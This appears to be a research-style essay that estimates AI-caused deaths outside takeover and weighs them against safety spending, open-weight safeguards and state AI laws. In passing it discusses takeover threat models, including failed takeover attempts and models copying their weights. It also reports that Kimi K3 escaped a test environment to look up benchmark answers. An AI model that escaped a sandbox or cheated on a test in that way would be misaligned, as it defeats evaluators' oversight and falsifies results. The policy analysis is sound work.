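An AI that tries to seize power and fails could still kill many people. Greenblatt points out that if many AIs escape human control, it becomes more likely that at least one of them would benefit from causing mass death, for instance by releasing a disease. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity might be too weak to succeed.

Deaths from a failed takeover attempt belong in neither total if no takeover ever follows. For example, a 10% chance over ten years of a failed attempt that kills 10 million people would mean a million expected deaths, more than the higher estimate for misuse, war and accidents combined. Adding those deaths to the other causes would raise L* from 0.18% to about 0.43% if a takeover is 5% likely. But misaligned AI would have caused them, so comparing takeover with everything else would understate the deaths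 from misaligned AI. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce these deaths even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover.

### Uncertain lethality and low lethality

People who say that a takeover would leave most humans alive may mean only that this is the most likely outcome. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that a takeover kills 1% of people and a 10% chance that it kills everyone. The most likely death toll is 1%, but the formula should use the average, 10.9%. With Christiano's other numbers, using 1% instead would cut expected takeover deaths from about 190 million to 18 million.

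When other causes are expected to kill few people, it is very hard to argue that they outweigh takeover. With a break-even lethality of 0.03%, a 0.03% chance that a takeover kills everyone is enough to match them. Anyone arguing that other causes kill more would have to be at least 99.97% sure that a takeover would leave some survivors, and also think that it would otherwise kill nobody. None of the arguments about alien trade, cheap shelters or bloodless coups could justify that much confidence. The required confidence falls to 97% for a break-even lethality of 3%, and to 59% for Christiano's 41%.

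The average lethality should also cover only the futures in which a takeover happens. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. If it is slow, the chance of takeover is 1% and a takeover kills 10% of people. If it is fast, the chance is 20% and a takeover kills 80%. A simple average of the two lethalities is 45%, but nearly all takeovers happen in the fast case, so the right figure is about 77%. A simple average would instead be too high if weaker AIs were less likely to win but killed more people when they did.

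### Timing and overlapping risks

Expected deaths from war, misuse and takeover can be added together even if fast progress makes all three more likely. But comparing them is misleading if the estimates rest on different assumptions, such as a forecast of epidemics under slow progress and a takeover probability that assumes rapid progress.

L* also depends on how many years are counted, because AI can kill people through misuse, war and accidents every year, whereas a successful takeover happens only once. If those causes kill 70,000 people a year for 50 years instead of ten, and the chance of takeover stays at 5% for the whole period, L* rises from 0.18% to about 0.9%. A late takeover would also kill fewer of the people alive today, since about 60 million people die every year anyway. Greenblatt's definition of extinction allows it to take up to 300 years after the takeover, by which time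 almost everyone now living would have died of something else.

One disaster can also change the chance of another. An epidemic that kills a million people might frighten governments into restricting AI, which would make a takeover less likely. A nuclear war might destroy the data centers that a takeover would depend on, or push the survivors to give more power to their AIs.

People spared a takeover could still die from the other causes. Christiano gives humans a 78% chance of avoiding a takeover. If all of his 9% chance of mass death from other causes falls within that 78%, the risk in a world without a takeover is about 11.5%. Preventing every takeover would expose the other 22% of futures to that risk, adding deaths from war and misuse equal to about 2.5% of humanity. Expected deaths would therefore fall by about 8.5% of humanity, not the full 11% expected from takeover.

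## Do deaths outside takeover justify large spending on AI safety?

Most of the deaths that AI safety work might prevent would come from a takeover, so they drop out of the estimate for someone who expects a takeover to spare almost everybody. On the more plausible estimates, preventing all the remaining deaths would be worth at most about $30 billion a year to the United States, and a government should pay only for the deaths its spending would prevent. That could justify a few billion dollars a year, but not the hundreds of billions that one economist's model supports, unless AI is likely to cause additional epidemics or wars that kill tens of millions of people.

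### How a government prices a fall in risk

When governments decide whether to pay for safer roads or cleaner air, they need to compare the cost with the lives saved. American agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, the sum a government will pay to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it from surveys, from what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets, and from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The life is called "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose death would be prevented.

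The most a government should spend is then:

B = q × n × V ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here q is the fall in each person's risk of death, n the number of people, V the value of a statistical life, r the annual discount rate and t the number of years until the benefit arrives. Cutting the risk for 340 million Americans by one in a million would save 340 lives, worth $3.4 billion at $10 million a life. American agencies have used discount rates of 3% and 7%. If the benefit came ten years later, it would be worth about $2.5 billion today at 3% and $1.7 billion at 7%.

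The value assigned to a life also varies. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The calculations below use $10 million unless otherwise noted.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

People who argue for spending heavily to prevent catastrophes often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't base policy on that, since most voters don't care enough about future generations to accept the cost. They argue that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify heavy spending.

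They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. The probabilities over a century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade, which gives each American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

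Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of measures including prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, the measures would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%.

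Those inputs are deliberately cautious. If the measures cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which the two think more likely, and each life is worth $11.8 million, the benefit at a 3% discount rate is over 20 times the cost. But health economists often value a year of healthy life at a fixed sum. At $100,000 a year, the benefit under the cautious inputs falls to $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

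Ord's 10% for AI is the input to Shulman and Thornley's calculation that depends on takeover being lethal. It is his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, which could leave people alive but permanently powerless, but they treat all of it as the chance that AI kills at least 5 billion people. A takeover that killed a tenth of humanity wouldn't meet their definition of a catastrophe. Leaving AI out lowers their estimate of the risk per decade from 1.85% to about 0.8%, so the same 0.1-point cut would have to remove an eighth of the risk instead of about an eighteenth.

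That still seems possible, and their argument holds up mainly because so little of it is about AI. Of the $320 billion in costs they itemize, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and almost $300 billion is for biological measures. They add that the biological measures would pay off even if they only prevented pandemics like COVID-19. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. This is a good argument for pandemic prevention, but it would be just as good if nobody had invented AI, so we can't learn much from it about how much to spend on AI safety.

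### A 1% risk and $100,000 a person

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches far larger sums for AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000 in the United States. If the risk were spread over two decades, the country might reasonably spend 5% of GDP a year to avoid it. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, though he doesn't claim that they gave up the right amount.

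The $100,000 is what a person would pay to remove the risk completely, and no spending program is certain to do that. Jones therefore builds a model in which a country chooses how much to spend each year before a single moment of danger. In his main case, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, bringing the risk down from 1% to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year.

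He also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but it was zero in a third of them. The 8.1% average isn't quite the best level for someone who doesn't know which inputs are right. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and suggested at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

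The runs with no spending follow from a simple rule, which Jones derives as an approximation. Some spending is worthwhile only if:

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so their product is 3. If the original risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, W would be 0.06 and the product would be 0.3, so the country should spend nothing.

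The share of people a takeover would kill matters a great deal here, because Jones's model assumes that an AI catastrophe kills everyone. He has in mind not only a takeover but also malicious people using AI to design a virus. If the 1% is the chance of a takeover, however, and a takeover would kill 10% of people, each person's risk of death is 0.1% and no spending is justified. With his other inputs unchanged, a takeover would have to kill about a third of humanity for any spending to be worthwhile.

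### What the tournament forecasts would justify

Less alarming forecasts also support a lot of spending. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to forecasts from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. If such a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the lowest toll that counted in the tournament, that means 7.1 million expected deaths, about 300,000 of them American.

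At $7 million a life and a 3% discount rate, cutting this risk by a hundredth, from 0.73% to about 0.72%, would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States, or about $300 million a year over 28 years. The same proportional cut would be worth $21 billion for nuclear war and $44 billion for all catastrophes together. The AI experts in the tournament put the risk at 5%, which would raise the AI figure to about $58 billion.

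This calculation doesn't require human extinction, but the forecasters didn't say how much of their 0.73% came from takeover, so someone who doubts that a takeover would be lethal can't tell how much of the result to accept. If half of the 0.73% came from takeover, the other half would be worth $4.2 billion. The 7.1 million deaths are also equivalent to about 250,000 a year, more than three times the highest total for misuse, war and accidents in the earlier estimates. Takeover may account for some of that gap. The rest could be because the superforecasters looked as far ahead as 2050, when AI might be much more dangerous than in the next few years.

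### The case without takeover deaths

Take the extra 1.2-point annual chance of a large epidemic from the 2025 survey, and suppose that each epidemic kills a million people worldwide. If everyone is equally at risk, about 42,500 of the dead would be American. The added risk would then cost 510 American lives a year in expectation:

1.2% × 42,500 × $10 million ≈ $5 billion a year

This is the most the United States should pay to remove the whole added risk, or $15 a person. If each epidemic killed 100 million people, the limit would be about $500 billion a year, or $1,500 a person.

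The table also includes the estimate of 3,300 to 70,000 additional deaths a year from all causes except takeover. The last column shows the value of preventing a tenth of the deaths.

| Source of added deaths | Deaths a year, worldwide | Worth to the US of preventing all | Worth of preventing a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, low estimate | 3,300 | $1.4 billion | $140 million |
| Epidemics that kill 1 million | 12,000 | $5.1 billion | $510 million |
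| All causes, high estimate | 70,000 | $30 billion | $3 billion |
| Epidemics that kill 100 million | 1.2 million | $510 billion | $51 billion |

For comparison, a 1% chance over ten years of a takeover that kills half of humanity would mean 4 million expected deaths a year, and preventing them would be worth about $1.7 trillion a year to the United States. Deaths outside takeover therefore justify 60 to 1,200 times less spending, unless AI leads to much larger epidemics or wars than expected.

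Americans would probably suffer more than an equal share of the deaths in a nuclear war with Russia, and less in one between India and Pakistan. The table leaves out illness and lost income, which can matter as much as the deaths. The $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19 assumed 625,000 American deaths, or about $26 million per death. At that rate, the $5 billion for epidemics that kill a million people would become $13 billion.

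Other countries would benefit too and could share the cost. If a group of governments valued every life in the world at $10 million, preventing all the deaths would be worth $33 billion a year under the low estimate and $700 billion under the high one. No such group exists, and poorer countries use much lower values. But Shulman and Thornley point out that a measure too expensive for the United States alone could still be worth funding jointly.

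### How much risk would the money remove?

Jones assumes that safety spending reduces risk much less per dollar than Shulman and Thornley do. In Jones's main case, the first 1% of a year's GDP, about $310 billion, would cut the chance of extinction by only about 0.0035 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is more than 20 times as much per dollar. They don't defend the 0.1 in detail, but ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

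If Jones's assumption also held for misuse, war and accidents, deaths from these causes would not justify any spending on AI safety. Even the high estimate of 70,000 deaths a year gives each person only a 0.009% chance of dying from these causes over ten years. Jones's rule would give 0.03, far below the required 1. Epidemics that kill 100 million people would give 0.45, which is still too low.

However, that assumption is probably much too pessimistic for biological weapons. The experts in the 2025 survey expected well-protected private models and DNA screening to remove about 90% of the added risk, and nobody expects those measures to cost anything close to a year's GDP. The forecast could be wrong, but it covers specific measures, and nobody has a comparable forecast for most other kinds of safety work.

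Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the effect of moving an AI company's computing power from customers to safety research. In the main version, this cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 25% to 14%, a little under half. If the chance starts at 75%, it falls to 51%. These figures depend on an assumed rate of progress in safety research, so they only illustrate what a large effort might do.

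Spending could also do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's estimate (an "OOM" is a factor of ten), noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. The commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year would add to the danger. The worry seems reasonable when a small field's funding grows suddenly, but it applies less to measures such as DNA screening, which don't require anyone to build more capable AI.

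### Current spending

Philanthropists spend much more on AI safety than they did a few years ago. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026, with some grants counted twice. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. In 2020, Ord estimated worldwide spending on AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million.

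AI companies' own spending is harder to estimate. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 6% would be about $2.4 billion a year if all of it had gone to research, but much of it goes to serving customers. The share is also a poor measure of effort because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, as Anthropic itself noted, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

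On the low estimate of non-takeover deaths, donors alone already spend more than preventing all of them would be worth to the United States. On the high estimate, spending $1.8 billion would be worthwhile for the United States if it prevented about 6% of the deaths. In practice, it would probably have to prevent a larger share, because some of the money goes to research on takeover that may do nothing about epidemics or war.

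So Jones's claim that the country spends far too little depends heavily on the risk of extinction. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it "straightforward" to justify $100 billion a year. Preventing all the deaths in the high estimate, excluding those from takeover, would be worth less than a third of that.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Nobody can check a 1.2-point rise in the annual chance of an epidemic against past experience with AI, and the chance of a takeover is even harder to estimate. Shulman and Thornley argue that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because a risk above some low value is often enough to justify the spending. Near misses and statistical models of past disasters also provide some evidence.

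This reply is good when the benefit is 20 times the cost, because the probabilities could be several times too high without changing the decision. It is much weaker when deaths from takeover are excluded. On the low estimate, a $1 billion program would have to prevent about 70% of the remaining deaths to be worthwhile, so if that estimate were even modestly too high, the program would be a waste of money.

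Uncertainty can also strengthen the case, because a government should use the average death toll across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI-enabled epidemics would kill a million people each on average and a 10% chance that they would kill 100 million. The average is then 10.9 million, and removing the added risk would be worth about $56 billion a year, compared with $5 billion if the average were certain to be a million. But nearly all of that extra value comes from the 10% chance, which is a guess. With a 1% chance, the total would be about $10 billion.

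### Many catastrophes, one budget

Even if preventing any one of several catastrophes is worth the cost, preventing all of them may not be. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two disasters, each certain to halve people's consumption at some later date unless prevented. To prevent one, people would give up 40% of their consumption, now and later. To prevent both, they would give up 60% rather than 80%, because each further sacrifice hurts more as they become poorer.

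Now suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Preventing either one alone looks worthwhile, since it is worth 40%. But once people have paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only a third of what they have left, which is less than the 35% it costs. They therefore do best by preventing only one. With more than two disasters, the best ones to prevent aren't always those with the highest ratio of benefit to cost.

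This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to spend 16% of GDP on AI and similar amounts on pandemics and nuclear war. It matters much less for spending to prevent the deaths outside takeover. Martin and Pindyck show that the ordinary rule still works for projects that are small compared with the economy, provided there aren't too many of them, and $30 billion is about 0.1% of American GDP. They also find that people are willing to pay more to prevent one danger when they face others too. In their example, people would give up only 33% to prevent a disaster if it were the only one.

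However, their main model concerns lost income. With deaths, other dangers can have the opposite effect, because a person saved from an epidemic might die in a takeover instead. A 5% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity would lower the value of preventing other deaths by about 2.5% at most, too little to change any conclusion here.

### Would safety delay life-saving medicine?

About 60 million people die every year, mostly from diseases that AI might help to treat. In earlier work summarized in his slides, Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for 10% annual growth. Someone who isn't very averse to risk would accept a 33% chance, and a more cautious person 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even the cautious person would accept about 25%, because dying from AI is about as bad for them as dying from cancer.

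The objection is especially strong when takeover deaths are left out. Suppose that AI medicine would prevent 1% of the world's deaths, or 600,000 a year (an invented figure). A safety measure that prevented every death from misuse, war and accidents for ten years would save between 33,000 and 700,000 people. If the measure also delayed the medicine, a delay of three weeks would cancel the benefit on the low estimate, and a delay of about 14 months would cancel it on the high estimate.

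The result is very different for takeover. A one-year delay would lead to the same 600,000 deaths, but it would save more lives than that in expectation if it cut the chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity by more than 0.015 percentage points. Someone who thinks a takeover would spare almost everyone therefore has much less reason to support slowing AI down, at least if they count only deaths.

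Safety spending doesn't have to slow AI, though. In Gan's model, the computing power for safety research would otherwise serve customers, so new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. The result is within one percentage point of the result from the best tested policy that also takes computing power from capabilities research. Customers lose some services, which could delay some medicines because a few customers may be developing drugs. Screening DNA orders or checking targets before a military strike should delay medicine even less.

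### Cheaper ways to save lives

Donors face a different comparison from governments. A US agency that values an American life at $10 million wouldn't otherwise spend the money on malaria nets in Africa, but a donor might. A comment on the tournament calculation puts the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes these nets, at about $5,000. At that price, preventing 70,000 deaths would cost $350 million, and preventing 3,300 would cost about $17 million.

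Donors expect to spend $1.8 billion on AI safety in 2026. Even by the high estimate, that is at least five times what preventing every death outside takeover would be worth to them. If they cared only about the number of deaths, and expected a takeover to kill almost nobody, they should give most of that money to malaria nets. A 1% chance over ten years of a takeover that kills half of humanity would add $20 billion a year to the value of preventing all the deaths.

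The cheapest opportunities won't last forever. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive projects AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, and its seven founders have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that this was a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty.

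At $5,000 a life, $40 billion would save 8 million people a year, but malaria kills only about 600,000. Donors would soon have to fund more expensive ways of saving lives, and AI safety would compare better. If the cost of saving a life rose to $50,000, preventing all the deaths in the high estimate would be worth $3.5 billion a year. Even then, spending $1.8 billion on AI safety would have to prevent about half of those deaths to be as cost-effective.

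### How many deaths would it take?

The table below shows how many deaths AI would have to add worldwide each year for a program to be worth its cost. The costs and the shares of deaths prevented are examples.

| Who pays | Annual cost | Share of deaths prevented | Added deaths a year needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | $100 million | 50% | 470 |
| US government | $1 billion | 10% | 24,000 |
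| US government | $10 billion | 10% | 240,000 |
| US government | $310 billion | 50% | 1.5 million |
| Donor who can save a life for $5,000 | $1 billion | 10% | 2 million |

The $1 billion government program is justified if the true number of deaths outside takeover is in the upper part of the range from 3,300 to 70,000 a year. The $10 billion program is justified only if disasters are much worse. For example, if AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, each epidemic would have to kill about 20 million people on average. The superforecasters' estimate of 250,000 deaths a year would also just justify the larger program, but only if none of those deaths came from takeover.

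Even if spending 1% of GDP prevented half the deaths, each epidemic would have to kill around 120 million people to justify it. For the donor, the figure is about 170 million. Someone who expects AI to cause disasters on that scale while humans remain in control, as Paul Christiano did in 2023, can defend very large budgets without mentioning takeover. The forecasts for the next few years don't support that argument.

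The $100 million program is much easier to justify. If a rule on DNA orders or a targeting check cost that much and prevented half of the deaths it was aimed at, it would be worth the money if AI added at least 470 such deaths a year. That is less than a fifth of the low estimate for biological weapons alone.

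## Which work would a case based on deaths pay for?

Someone who decides that a takeover would kill almost nobody may still have good reason to fund AI safety, but usually different work. Suppose a donor gives $10 million a year to alignment research because a takeover might kill billions of people. If the donor stops believing that, the risk of AI-enabled epidemics might still justify spending $10 million, but the money should then go to preventing them, for example by screening DNA orders. Deaths from epidemics would justify the original grant only if alignment research also prevented epidemics.

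### Matching the work to the deaths

The table lists the main kinds of work. The entries about takeover are rough judgments.

| Work | Deaths it mainly prevents | Does it also reduce takeover risk? | Is it AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Takeover, and accidents involving misaligned agents | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse | Epidemics and cyberattacks | Partly | Yes |
| DNA screening and pandemic defense | Epidemics | Slightly | No |
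| Protecting hospitals, power and water | Cyberattacks and other outages | Slightly | Mostly not |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Nuclear war | Somewhat | Partly |
| Safety engineering | Accidents | Somewhat | Yes |

Biological weapons and war account for over 90% of the estimated deaths outside takeover, and much of the work that would prevent those deaths has little to do with AI. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check its customers without knowing whether a suspicious buyer learned biology from a chatbot or a textbook. Most of the case for pandemic defense doesn't depend on AI either, because vaccines and wastewater monitoring also help against natural pandemics. By Madhav and colleagues' figures, reducing deaths from natural pandemics by 1% would prevent about 25,000 deaths a year, nearly as many as AI-enabled weapons would add at the top of the more plausible range.

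For nuclear war, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* recommends giving leaders more time to decide on a launch. One way is to move away from launch-on-warning, the practice of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy missile has landed. The essay suggests that countries could start by giving it up in peacetime. More time would help whether a false alarm came from an AI or a faulty satellite. A rule that AI may never launch a weapon is narrower, since leaders could still act on an AI's bad advice, but it would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to start a nuclear war. Either change depends mostly on diplomats and generals, so a donor could pay only for research and advocacy.

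Deaths are a poor argument for most cyber defenses. The illustrative estimate is roughly 170 additional deaths a year. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, preventing all of them would be worth only about $70 million a year to the United States. The economic damage, which Anterola and colleagues put at $68 billion a year, is a much better argument. Deaths are a somewhat stronger argument for defending hospitals, because most of the estimated deaths occur there.

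Safety engineering covers the ordinary precautions that stop one fault from becoming a disaster, such as independent backups, a working off switch and gradual releases. The hypothetical medical chatbot has a flaw that kills 100 of its 100 million users a day. If the company had first released the update to a random 1% of users, the flaw would have killed about one person a day, and the company could have found the flaw by comparing those users with the rest. An off switch and limits on what a system can access would also help against an AI that sought power, at least while it was too weak to get around them.

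Alignment research could save lives even if no AI ever took over, for example by stopping agents from breaking into a hospital to improve a test score. But the estimate for large AI accidents was only 100 deaths a year. Preventing all of them would be worth about $40 million a year to the United States, which wouldn't pay for much of the field. The case would be far stronger if AI agents ran biological laboratories or weapons.

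### Where the next dollar does most good

A funder who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible should spend each extra dollar where it prevents the most deaths. The cause that kills the most people may not be the best one to fund, because it could be very hard to reduce or already have plenty of funding.

| Cause | Expected deaths a year | Deaths prevented by the next $10 million a year | Cost per death prevented |
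|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that AI makes more likely | 20,000 | 20 | $500,000 |
| AI-enabled attacks on hospitals | 150 | 30 | $330,000 |

Nuclear war accounts for more than 99% of these deaths, but the next $10 million should go to hospitals. A funder who divided the money in proportion to deaths would give hospitals about $75,000, perhaps enough to protect one of them. But if a second $10 million for hospitals would prevent only 12 of the remaining 120 deaths, it should go to preventing nuclear war instead. A cause's share of deaths still matters because it limits how many deaths the work can prevent. In this example, spending on hospitals could prevent at most 150 deaths a year.

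For most of this work, nobody knows how many deaths an extra dollar would prevent. Biological safeguards have the best evidence, but even there the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast covers a whole set of measures and doesn't include their cost. Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate how capable a model would have to be before its biological risks justified extra protection, and concluded that there was too little evidence to give a number. A small budget might therefore do the most good by paying for better measurements, such as a trial of how much AI helps expert biologists.

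### Work that helps against several causes

A measure that reduces several risks should get credit for all the deaths it prevents. Suppose that making models refuse dangerous requests more reliably would prevent 250 deaths a year from biological weapons, a tenth of the 2,500 in the low estimate. Suppose it also lowered the chance of takeover by one ten-thousandth of its current value. If there is a 1% chance over ten years of a takeover that kills half of humanity, this side effect would save another 400 lives a year, more than the main effect. If a takeover would kill only one person in a thousand, the side effect would save less than one life a year. Funders who disagree about how many people a takeover would kill could therefore support the same project for different reasons.

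Better refusals may not help much against takeover. A model that keeps to its developer's rules under pressure from a terrorist might also keep to them when another AI asks for help in escaping. But a misaligned model could refuse every dangerous request from users and still pursue its own goals unprompted. Developers can train refusals on examples of bad requests, whereas they may not recognize a bad plan that a model comes up with itself.

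Other safeguards more clearly address both misuse and misalignment. Protecting a model's weights makes them harder for a criminal to steal, and harder for the model to copy to a computer outside the company's control. Monitoring can catch an agent that breaks into a network, whether or not a hacker told it to. Removing a dangerous skill also works in both cases, because a model that can't break into a hospital's computers can't do so on a criminal's instructions or on its own initiative.

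### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Many safeguards depend on the developer running the model. When users reach it through the company's own service, the company can block requests, watch for attacks, ban customers and fix weaknesses. Once it releases the weights openly, anyone can run a copy without those protections, or train the copy further to remove its refusals. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier:

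Added harm = s × added harm with public access through the developer's service

The multiplier s is 1 for a model that the public can use only through the developer's service. It is below 1 if the developer serves only vetted customers, and can be above 1 for open weights. For example, if a hosted model would add 100 deaths a year and s were 3, an open release would add 300. A filter that cut this by a fifth would leave 240, still more than twice as many as the hosted model. (The 100, the 3 and the fifth are all made up.)

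Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had weak safeguards even before anyone removed them. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers report that the safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

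For the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills, according to Baptista (2026) in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This kind of safeguard stays in place when someone copies the weights, because a user can't switch a missing skill back on. A determined user could still try to teach the model that skill by training it on hacking material.

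Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. The older K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that general coding skill is useful for hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training on top, covering hundreds of kinds of task.

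Attackers can also switch to another model. Moonshot reports that V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test. If no other open model did better, Moonshot's cuts lowered the best score available to attackers from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half the drop in K3.1 Pro's own score. The cuts would do more good if other developers made them too. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind likewise expects its own safety rules to work for society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

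Nobody can convert these scores into deaths, and the skills that Moonshot removed also help defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Hospitals run many such systems. A model that is worse at finding flaws may therefore give hospitals less help while attackers use a rival model.

K3 also had problems besides hacking. Constantin reports that in August it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Removing hacking material might make such an escape harder, but it wouldn't reduce the model's inclination to cheat, which is a problem for alignment research.

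### How the law defines a catastrophe

Some American states now define catastrophic risk from AI partly by a number of deaths. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

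- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

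These definitions put epidemics, cyberattacks and takeover under one threshold, but they leave out many other deaths that AI could cause. Both laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government, which covers most of what the American military does. A flaw in a medical chatbot that killed thousands of people one at a time would probably not count either, because it wouldn't be a single incident and the model wouldn't have done any of the listed things. A cyberattack that a human closely supervised would probably not count unless the model had also escaped someone's control.

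The threshold is also not useful for deciding how to divide a budget. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 51 people and a 1% chance of an epidemic that kills 100 million could both qualify as catastrophic risks, but the epidemic risk has about two million times as many expected deaths.

Most of the duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect their model weights. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send state officials a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if someone is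 in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In New York, a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

New York's law and a similar Illinois law with an almost identical definition both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires large developers to have annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

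California and New York set no maximum probability of catastrophe and no minimum budget for preventing one. Developers choose their own danger thresholds, which differ widely. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm to expect. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a separate category from its policy in February 2026. Companies could therefore comply with the same law while accepting very different numbers of expected deaths.

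### Should funders look beyond loss of control?

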